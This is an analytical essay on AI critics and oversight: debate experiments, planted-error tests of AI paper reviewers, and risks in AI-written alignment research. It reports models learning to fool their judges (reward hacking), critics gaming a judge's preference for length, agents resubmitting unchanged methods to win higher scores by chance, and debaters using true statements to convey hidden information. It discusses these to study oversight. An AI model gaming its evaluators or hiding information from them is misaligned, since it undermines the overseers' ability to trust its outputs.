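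Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. When the judge saw the answer and one critique, with no replies, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. So a developer who wants a label for an existing answer can probably skip the extra rounds. These tasks have checkable answers, though, and a single counterexample can show that an answer is wrong. Replies may matter more where an objection can be true but irrelevant, as in the speed-limit example.

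Replies may also matter more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker, frozen model as judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques. The solution's author was rewarded with the share of eight judge votes that it won, and the critic with the remaining share.

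Without a critic, the author model learned to fool the judge, and the author model's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the author model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program rewarded correct answers directly. The author model fooled a weaker judge sooner, but letting the author model reply made up for this.

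The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably game the judge unless developers restrict it. A critic rewarded for persuading a judge can therefore be over-optimised, just as an author model can.

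### Debates in front of people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on obscure scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each judge chose between two statements, then either read a debate or talked to a single adviser, and then chose again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

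Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group improved significantly, but it also started ten points lower. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores has a standard error of about 7.6 points. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrects people than that it works better than an adviser. With only two options, 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

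Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of judges voted after reading the debate, with more confident judges' votes counting for more. Discussing the debate together did not improve accuracy further. Among all judges who had read debates, accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 75.0% among the most confident 28%. A team could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck.

Weaker models gained less from debate than people did. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models already knew most of the answers, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. A developer who replaces human judges with a model to save money can't assume that the model will benefit from debate as people did.

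### Persuasive models and a judge who hears both sides

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were better than skilled people at changing minds. Across 16,088 text conversations, people rated their agreement with a position, such as a UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model or a person. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, talking to a model increased people's charity donations by more than three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser did.

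The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. A model held to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also barely noticed falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

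Each person in these experiments talked to one persuader with no opponent, as a judge does with a lone adviser, so the result is a good reason to distrust that set-up. It also suggests that a person arguing against an AI author's false claim will often fail to convince an audience, which is an argument for AI critics. However, the study measured opinions about policies, so it can't show whether the models made people more or less accurate.

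When two copies of one model debate, they are equally persuasive, so much of any advantage from persuasive skill should cancel out. The result then depends on whether the side with the truth has an easier job, which it may not if judges reward the number of claims. Suppose the author makes twelve claims in its turn and the critic has room to answer three. That is enough if the critic knows which claim is false. But if several are doubtful and the judge counts unanswered claims as points for the author, the author wins by making more claims. In the game that Irving and colleagues described, a debater follows a single line of argument, and switching to another counts as admitting defeat. This rule, like Kenton and colleagues' word limit, makes it less useful to make many claims.

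*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of persuasion with an opponent present. In it, 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stay with readers. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. None of the four techniques had a significant effect alone.

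The study probably overstates how well such tricks work in a real debate. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy in the rewritten version. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But even an effect half as large would matter in training, because an author model would receive slightly more reward for the tricks in every round.

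Persuasion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months and found that the models' effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is little help to developers, because they record the judge's verdict straight after the debate and train on it.

A correct verdict doesn't rule out manipulation either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win with accurate statements while choosing them to convey something unrelated to the question. In the speed-limit debate, a model could argue correctly while always picking facts that make the mayor look incompetent. Each choice may convey very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking verdicts against known answers would not catch this, so someone would also have to read what the debaters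 chose to say.

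## Finding errors in research papers

Researchers usually want their papers to be right, so a critic rarely faces an opponent trained to fool it. But a paper is long, mixes mathematics, data and argument, and has no single test that shows whether its conclusion holds.

### Breaking a paper's reasoning on purpose

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers notice when a paper's results no longer support its claims. They started from 133 papers that AI and language-processing conferences had accepted. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini traced how the results supported the conclusions and how the conclusions supported the main finding. It then broke one of those links, in up to three ways:

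- It made the main finding stronger than the evidence, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause, or by changing a claim to beat certain earlier methods into a claim to beat "all existing models".
- It added a result that the experiments had never produced, such as a 7% improvement alongside the real one of 5%.
- It weakened or reversed a result and left the conclusion as it was. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

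AI reviews can change when only the wording of a paper changes, so Dycke and Gurevych compared the broken copies with harmless ones as well as with the original. In the harmless copies, a model switched some sentences between active and passive, swapped American and British spelling, added small language errors or moved captions and tables. Each reviewer read the original and all its copies. The researchers measured how much the review of each copy differed from the review of the original in the number of soundness topics covered, the share of positive statements and the overall score. A reviewer that noticed the broken reasoning should change its review more for the broken copies than for the harmless ones.

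None of the twelve AI reviewers distinguished broken copies from harmless ones to a statistically significant degree on any of the three measures. The reviewers included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two models fine-tuned on real peer reviews. For the reviewer that reacted most, the average gap between broken and harmless copies was about an eighth of the normal variation among harmless ones.

To check that the test could detect a reaction, the researchers simulated a reviewer that always noticed the flaw. It paraphrased a fixed review of the original and, for each broken copy, added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. The test found a significant difference in its reviews. However, paraphrases of one review presumably vary much less than fresh reviews do. Real reviews of an original and a harmless copy shared only 27% to 57% of their points, so the test could easily miss a modest reaction.

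The measures also don't record whether a review mentioned the planted flaw, only whether the review as a whole became more critical. Some of the flaws were debatable. Human annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed with each other only weakly on this question (a chance-corrected score of 0.20). The test is good evidence that AI reviewers of early 2025 did not change their overall opinion of a paper when an edit broke its reasoning, but weaker evidence that they missed the flaw.

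### Planting 357 errors in 30 preprints

Zubeldia and colleagues used newer models and a more direct measure, which was whether the review identified the planted error. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all newer than the models' training data. Besides a clean copy, each paper had three altered copies, and each altered copy contained one error of each of four types. The errors came in three severities:

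| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A value from a cited paper, slightly misquoted | A method credited to the wrong source | A cited conclusion reversed |
| Numbers | Abstract and body differ in the second decimal | Two digits swapped | Percentages that add up to more than 100% |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | An operator swapped | An equation whose units cannot match |
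| General | A typo | Methods and results that disagree | An abstract that contradicts the body |

One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total. Three models from different companies decided by majority vote whether each review had caught each error. A person checked these decisions for only one paper.

The researchers compared twelve reviewers. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. Two were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available paper reviewers. The last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines models from several companies, uses computer algebra, runs code and retrieves the cited papers.

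The table shows the share of planted errors that seven of them caught. The first five columns of figures are for astrophysics.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All types | All types, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
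| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 51.1% | 40.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

With only 15 papers in each field, the totals are uncertain by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points either way, and the figures for single error types often by 10 to 15. Even so, good reviewers clearly catch most wrong numbers and most internal contradictions, and they miss most misused citations in astrophysics. Results also vary widely by model. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini caught 11.9%. The long prompt raised Gemini's totals by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning. The two public reviewers that run on small models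 fine-tuned for the job caught under 3% of errors, even in machine learning, the field they had trained on.

The three best reviewers caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Some of the errors they didn't report may not count as failures, since leaving out typos arguably makes a referee report better.

#### What the tools added

Running code helped find errors that a script could check. Claude Code and a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 used the same model and the same long prompt, but only Claude Code could run programs. In astrophysics papers, it caught 12 percentage points more of the wrong numbers and 16 points more of the mathematical errors. In machine learning papers, which contain fewer numbers and equations to check, running programs made no significant difference. The agent also needed a prompt that led it to use its tools. With a one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no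 scripts in astrophysics and caught 28.8% of the errors, compared with 61.0% with the long prompt.

It is less clear that computer algebra helps find more errors. Skepthical, which uses it to check equations, caught 73.8% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics, the same share as GPT-5.5 with the short prompt and no tools. Computer algebra may instead make reported errors easier to verify, because an author can rerun the algebra program but has to go back through the derivation to check a model's unsupported claim that an equation is wrong.

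Reading the cited papers gave the largest benefit of any tool, but only in astrophysics. Claude Code could download papers but never did, whereas Skepthical has to. Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. In machine learning, Claude Code caught slightly more than Skepthical (60.0% against 53.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. Zubeldia and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the fields. A reader with a general knowledge of the field could catch 14 of the 45 machine-learning citation errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to have learned the machine-learning literature better. Retrieval therefore helps most in fields that the model has learned less well.

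Despite these gains, Skepthical did not catch significantly more errors than GPT-5.5 with a shortened version of the long prompt, which caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning ones. Skepthical makes more calls and uses several companies' models, so its lead elsewhere could come from either. Someone setting up a paper critic could reasonably start with one strong model and a careful prompt, then add retrieval if citations matter.

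#### Complaints about clean papers

The judges called few of most reviewers' complaints about the clean copies clearly false, usually under 10%. About 3% of the general complaints were false, compared with 30% of the mathematical ones in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Half of all the false complaints were about mathematics.

Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which mathematical complaints were false, so its mistakes would count against the reviewer. Skepthical's complaints had already been through the same kind of check. The 67% may therefore be too high, and Skepthical's low rate may understate its errors. Still, someone should rerun the derivation before a mathematical complaint reaches an editor.

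The false-positive rate, measured as a share of complaints, can also rise when authors have fewer false complaints to deal with. In machine learning, the long prompt cut GPT-5.5's complaints from 131 to 69 and its false complaints from 12 to 9, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%.

### Planted errors in clinical trials

In 2008, researchers asked 607 human reviewers to assess three papers about clinical trials without telling them that the papers contained planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. In October 2026, a preprint from Ruslan Rust's group at the University of Southern California gave the same papers to 15 language models. According to the Polish technology site GeekWeek, the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. On 58 trials published in 2026, the best result reached 99%. Memorisation is unlikely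 to explain this result, because most of those trials were published after the models' training ended. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look up the original versions.

Rust's group found that models reported flaws in 14–29% of the cases in which nobody had planted one. The meaning of these rates depends on whether a "case" is a paper or a check for a single type of error. If it is a paper, the model with the lowest rate reported a flaw in about one in seven unaltered trials. If it is a check for one of the study's 14 error types, a model with a 14% rate would report at least one error in about 88% of unaltered papers ($1 - 0.86^{14}$, assuming independent checks). Some of these reports may be correct, because published trials contain real flaws.

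The preprint acknowledges a weakness in its comparison with people. Nobody told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first flaw serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models can also draw on today's guidelines for trials, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008. The 96% figure is more relevant to an author revising a draft, who needs to find every flaw, than to an editor deciding whether to publish, who may need only one fatal flaw.

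Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them, according to the Russian news report *Large Language Models Beat People at Detecting Methodological Errors in Clinical Trials* (Gomenyuk, 2026). The same company made both judges and the winning model, and Mahmud's judges had favoured their own companies' models. An answer key leaves less room for such favouritism than an open question about quality does.

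Models have scored much lower in other tests on published science. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Weaker models can't fully explain the low scores, because open models found 66–89% in Rust's test. Trials follow strict and familiar rules, which makes departures easier to recognise, whereas Hamroun's flaws were specific to each article's field. A high score on trials is probably a poor guide to how well a model would find flaws in a cell biology paper.

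Omissions may be harder to detect than mistakes, even in trials. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well models could check trial reports against CONSORT, the standard checklist of what such reports must contain. The models recognised items that a paper reported well but did not reliably notice missing items or methodological flaws. They were a year older than the ones Rust's group used, so part of the difference may be because models have improved.

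### Mistakes that authors made themselves

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. One GPT-5 call looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations and cross-references, and another discarded those it classified as false positives. The checker did not assess novelty, experimental design or writing quality.

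The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Papers from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, averaged 3.8 flagged mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. More than half of the flagged mistakes across all the papers were in mathematics. Longer papers don't fully explain the rise, because the count also went up when the checker read only the first ten pages. The researchers did not measure the checker's precision separately for each year, so an increase in false flags could explain some of the rise.

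To measure precision, the researchers themselves reviewed 316 mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They included only papers with at least one mistake that the checker had rated as potentially substantive, so precision may differ on other papers. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60%. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

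If those two rates held for the 2025 NeurIPS papers, the average paper would contain about eight objective mistakes ($5.9 \times 0.832 / 0.6 \approx 8.2$), and the checker would raise about one false flag per paper. Most of the real mistakes it found were minor. One of the more serious was a dataset size overstated by a factor of 100. The checker had no search tool, so it must have relied on information from its training to catch this, much as the reviewers in the benchmark relied on their knowledge of the machine-learning literature.

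Withdrawn papers are another source of natural errors, because their authors sometimes explain what went wrong. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests models on such papers and proposes using models to check manuscripts for quality rather than to write full reviews. Dycke and Gurevych object that collections of retracted papers often include problems such as plagiarised figures, which nobody could detect from the paper alone.

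### From objective errors to judgement

Experts can agree that a sum is wrong but disagree about whether the error matters or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Bianchi and colleagues' data include a small test of agreement about importance. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. People marked 86, including 62 of the checker's 76. The agreement is decent (kappa of about 0.66), but the test covers only mistakes that everyone already accepted as real, in a field where the model is strong.

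Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim is harder to score. GeekWeek reports that the models' most frequent complaint about the unaltered trials was that the results did not sufficiently support the conclusions. Suppose a trial shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the authors conclude that it will prevent strokes. A critic can object that the trial never counted strokes, and a cardiologist may answer that the link between blood pressure and strokes is well established. Whoever writes the answer key has to side with one of them when marking the objection as correct or as a false alarm.

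An audit of economics papers shows how large this middle ground can be. Pielke recounts in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that anonymous auditors used AI tools to check 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of wealth inequality feature in debates about taxing the rich. The auditors rated 147 of the problems they found as serious, classing 53 as defects and 94, nearly two-thirds, as contested choices. By their own account, none of these problems overturned a paper's core result, though the size of the effects often changed. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". The auditors published their findings but not their code or data, which makes the 53 defects hard for outsiders to confirm.

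AI reviewers are least consistent in their overall verdicts. In Hamroun's test on articles that had already passed peer review, 605 of the 800 AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so the second model's verdicts are useless to an editor.

#### Are AI reviews better than human ones?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, claim that AI reviews now beat expert human reviews on every measure they could construct. Times Higher Education describes the design. They run a Harvard service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before submission. They took 134 of its human reviews, written for 124 papers, and had Claude Opus review the same papers. GPT-5.5 then judged each pair by the service's own criteria and preferred the AI review every time.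 Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which would be 26 of 30 judgements if each editor rated every pair.

The editors' verdict covers only ten pairs, but it is more informative than the 100%, which comes from a model judging another model's writing. King and Worthington used a different company's model as judge, which avoids the most obvious form of self-preference, but Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Both results measure which review a reader prefers, not which one makes fewer false complaints.

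In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls the paper provocative but overclaimed, and doubts that its evidence supports the headline claim. He ran the researchers' reviewing prompt on their paper, and the resulting report recommended major revision. Hamroun's evidence suggests that this recommendation means little by itself.

King and Worthington cite two earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews that had opposite results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. The models, fields and criteria all differed, so both results may be right.

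### Checking a draft before submission

Authors are better placed than editors to use a critic that is sometimes wrong. They know the data and the derivations, so they can dismiss a false complaint quickly, and nobody rejects their paper because of it. In the earlier value formula, both the effort of checking a finding and the harm from a false one are low, so it makes sense to show authors findings that an editor should not see without further checking.

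Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* cites a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, another major machine-learning conference. 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had found errors in their manuscript, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments before submitting. These are self-reports, and they don't show how many false complaints the authors read or how serious the errors were. The 31% suggests that authors also found some use for comments on whether their evidence was sufficient, which the planted-error tests don't cover.

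Some critics now rerun a paper's experiments. Qazinform describes a project by SAI Labs, whose agents extracted the main claims from 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026 and repeated the experiments where they could. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. An agent can fail because the claim is false, because the authors left out a setting or because the agent made a mistake, so a failed rerun is a reason to ask the authors but doesn't prove the paper wrong. Authors who run the same check on their own draft can find the cause much faster, since they have the original code and know which settings they used.

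A critic can be told to list errors separately from judgements. The first list would contain defects that a reader can confirm, each with its location and a calculation, script or quoted source. The second would contain doubts about design and interpretation, phrased as questions for the authors. An author or editor can check the defects quickly, but somebody who knows the field should answer the questions.

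## AI review of AI-written research

Authors who run a critic on their own draft usually want to find its errors. But an AI agent that writes papers may have been trained on people's approval, and it can write papers faster than people can read them. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. The company behind it then recruited volunteer reviewers, and in about three weeks 55 people wrote 282 reviews, but 26 of the papers received none.

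AI critics are an obvious way to keep up with AI-written research, but they would have to catch the errors that a model trained on approval has learned to get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this approach could fail in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

### How a safety assessment could go wrong

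They consider a plan in which a company uses its current AI agents to research whether the next generation will be safe, then repeats this with each new generation while people do less and less of the work. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They argue that the assessment could still be confidently wrong:

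1. Researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable model is safe, because that would mean letting it cause harm and watching. They measure proxies, such as scores on an honesty test, and judging what the proxies imply is one of the fuzzy tasks described earlier.
2. Training on people's approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for.
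3. Agents can produce a great many papers that share the same mistakes, because the same model wrote them all.
4. Some arguments for a model's safety may use ideas that no person can follow.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the release of a dangerous model could be what exposes the error. Their paper reports no new experiments, and the evidence for the four steps is uneven.

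### Measuring a proxy

Automated research can do well when it has good proxies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures of language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark, the trained model scores $s$ and a perfect score is 1, the method closes this share of the gap:

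$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The agent's score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks scores 50%, while a method that closes 90% on the first and 10% on the second scores 30%. An agent therefore gains little by fixing the failure on only one test.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures the proposals covered. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had one attempt and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods.

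People had chosen the benchmarks, and an agent could tell whether its idea worked after half an hour of training. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the result did not generalise. So the research was only as good as the benchmarks it used as proxies, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect. If nobody has built a benchmark for a kind of failure, the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research.

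The AI reviewers in this experiment also had narrow tasks. Before each run, one monitor checked the method's code for banned data, and another compared the code with the agent's written description of it. After the runs, a further check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A person can confirm findings like these from the code and logs.

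### Errors that get past reviewers

The best support for the claim about approval is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to raters. For whole research papers, most of the evidence concerns older models. It shows how AI reviewers judge papers written by agents, but doesn't compare the errors in those papers with errors in papers written by people.

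Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The organisers had tuned the instructions on past conference papers so that the models' scores would track human ones. The three models' scores still correlated only moderately with each other (0.48 on average), and GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 while Gemini's averaged 4.23.

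A human expert then read each of the 79 papers whose AI scores averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the scale. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it left experiments unfinished or showed only the good results. The AI reviewers also caught real problems. For example, all three noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its contents. The experts saw only papers that the models had scored highly, so the conference doesn't show whether the models rejected good papers.

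A second test had a similar result. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had six automated research systems write papers on the topics of eight prize-winning ones. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers that were long enough to review. Three human reviewers then assessed each accepted paper, and 59% of their assessments reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The AI and human overall scores correlated at 0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten papers, although the two groups agreed much better on soundness (0.77). Most of the research systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that AI reviewers have also accepted deliberately unsound papers.

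Some flaws in AI-written research are very hard to detect from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden flaws in the methods of such research. Auditors who had only the paper were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would score 50%. With the records of how the AI system did the work, they were right 81.5% of the time. A critic that reads only the paper may therefore do little better than chance on this kind of flaw, however capable it is.

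The volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers had the code, logs and raw results. They reported integrity problems, such as made-up citations or unverifiable results, in 47 of their 282 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers they covered. The system's automated checks for wrong numbers and overstated claims had not prevented these problems. Reviewers reported such problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest score, compared with 2.0% of those that gave the highest score awarded.

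This is some evidence against the worry that a flawed AI paper will look like a good one. But reviewers may look less carefully for fabrication in a paper they like, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors to become harder to see as agents take on more difficult work.

### Two open research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input data of a model for tables has changed in character. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model credits to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so already knew the problems well, graded the results.

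The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped those ideas when the results were poor, and written up negative findings that the evidence didn't support.

The agents could ask for AI reviews at any time, including from a copy of the model that saw only the PDF and a standard review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, though it mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It also raised many of the experts' main objections. For example, it had called the personality traits in the first paper hand-picked, and one expert wrote that they "appear hand-picked".

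But the AI reviews listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

The critics found the central flaws, but their reviews did not lead to good research. A useful critic of research probably needs to identify the one objection that is fatal to the paper, and the author model needs to start again in response. The experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were poor. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

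The graders assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had their own preferred approach to each question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them have publicly argued that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The failures were obvious to people who had spent months on the same question, unlike the compelling but wrong research that Bowkis and colleagues fear. But usually nobody will have spent months on a question before an agent answers it.

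### Many papers with one shared assumption

Suppose you think at first that there is a 50% chance the next model is scheming. Ten papers then each report evidence that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10}$ to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, in which case the papers tell you nothing. The probability of scheming is then

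$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 10\%$$

This is about a hundred times higher, even though a critic that checked the ten papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. A hundred more papers built on the same assumption would not bring the figure below 10%. A critic could help by listing the assumptions the papers share, but some will be hard for it to recognise because it makes them too.

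AI agents can produce very similar research, as Chen and colleagues' study shows. Of the methods their agents proposed to reduce giving in to users, 98% trained the model on its own better answers. For power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. This is probably partly because the agents shared a literature survey and could read one another's results. Benchmark scores kept rising, so the convergence did no visible harm.

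*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews overlap with one another much more than human reviews do.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows mathematically how such reviewers could entrench a mistake. In its model, an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and a share $r$ of those that disagree, whether or not they are right. Let $s$ be the share of papers that simply repeat the AI's answer, and $q$ the chance that an original paper is right. When the AI is wrong, the published papers still point to the right answer only if

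$$s < 1 - \frac{1}{q(1+r)}$$

Suppose original papers are right 80% of the time. If the referee accepts all dissenting papers, the field can correct the AI's mistake as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat it. If the referee accepts half of them, the limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the field repeats the mistake even when people write every paper without AI. Nobody has measured this acceptance rate, $r$, for a real AI referee. The model also assumes that the referee accepts correct and incorrect dissent at the same rate, whereas a critic that checked the evidence would accept correct dissent more often.

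Combining different AI critics catches more errors, but not all of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found that the best single system caught 71 of 100 planted errors in psychology papers, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Unstated assumptions are also missing from the page, so adding critics may not reveal them.

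### Arguments that people cannot follow

Machine-checked proofs are the best example of arguments that people can trust without following them. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, and many of the results came with machine-checked proofs. A reader can trust such a proof however long or strange it is, as long as its formal statement matches the paper's claim.

A proof checker gives the author model a target that a program can measure, as the benchmark scores did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But alignment research has no formal statement of "this model will be honest" for a proof checker to verify.

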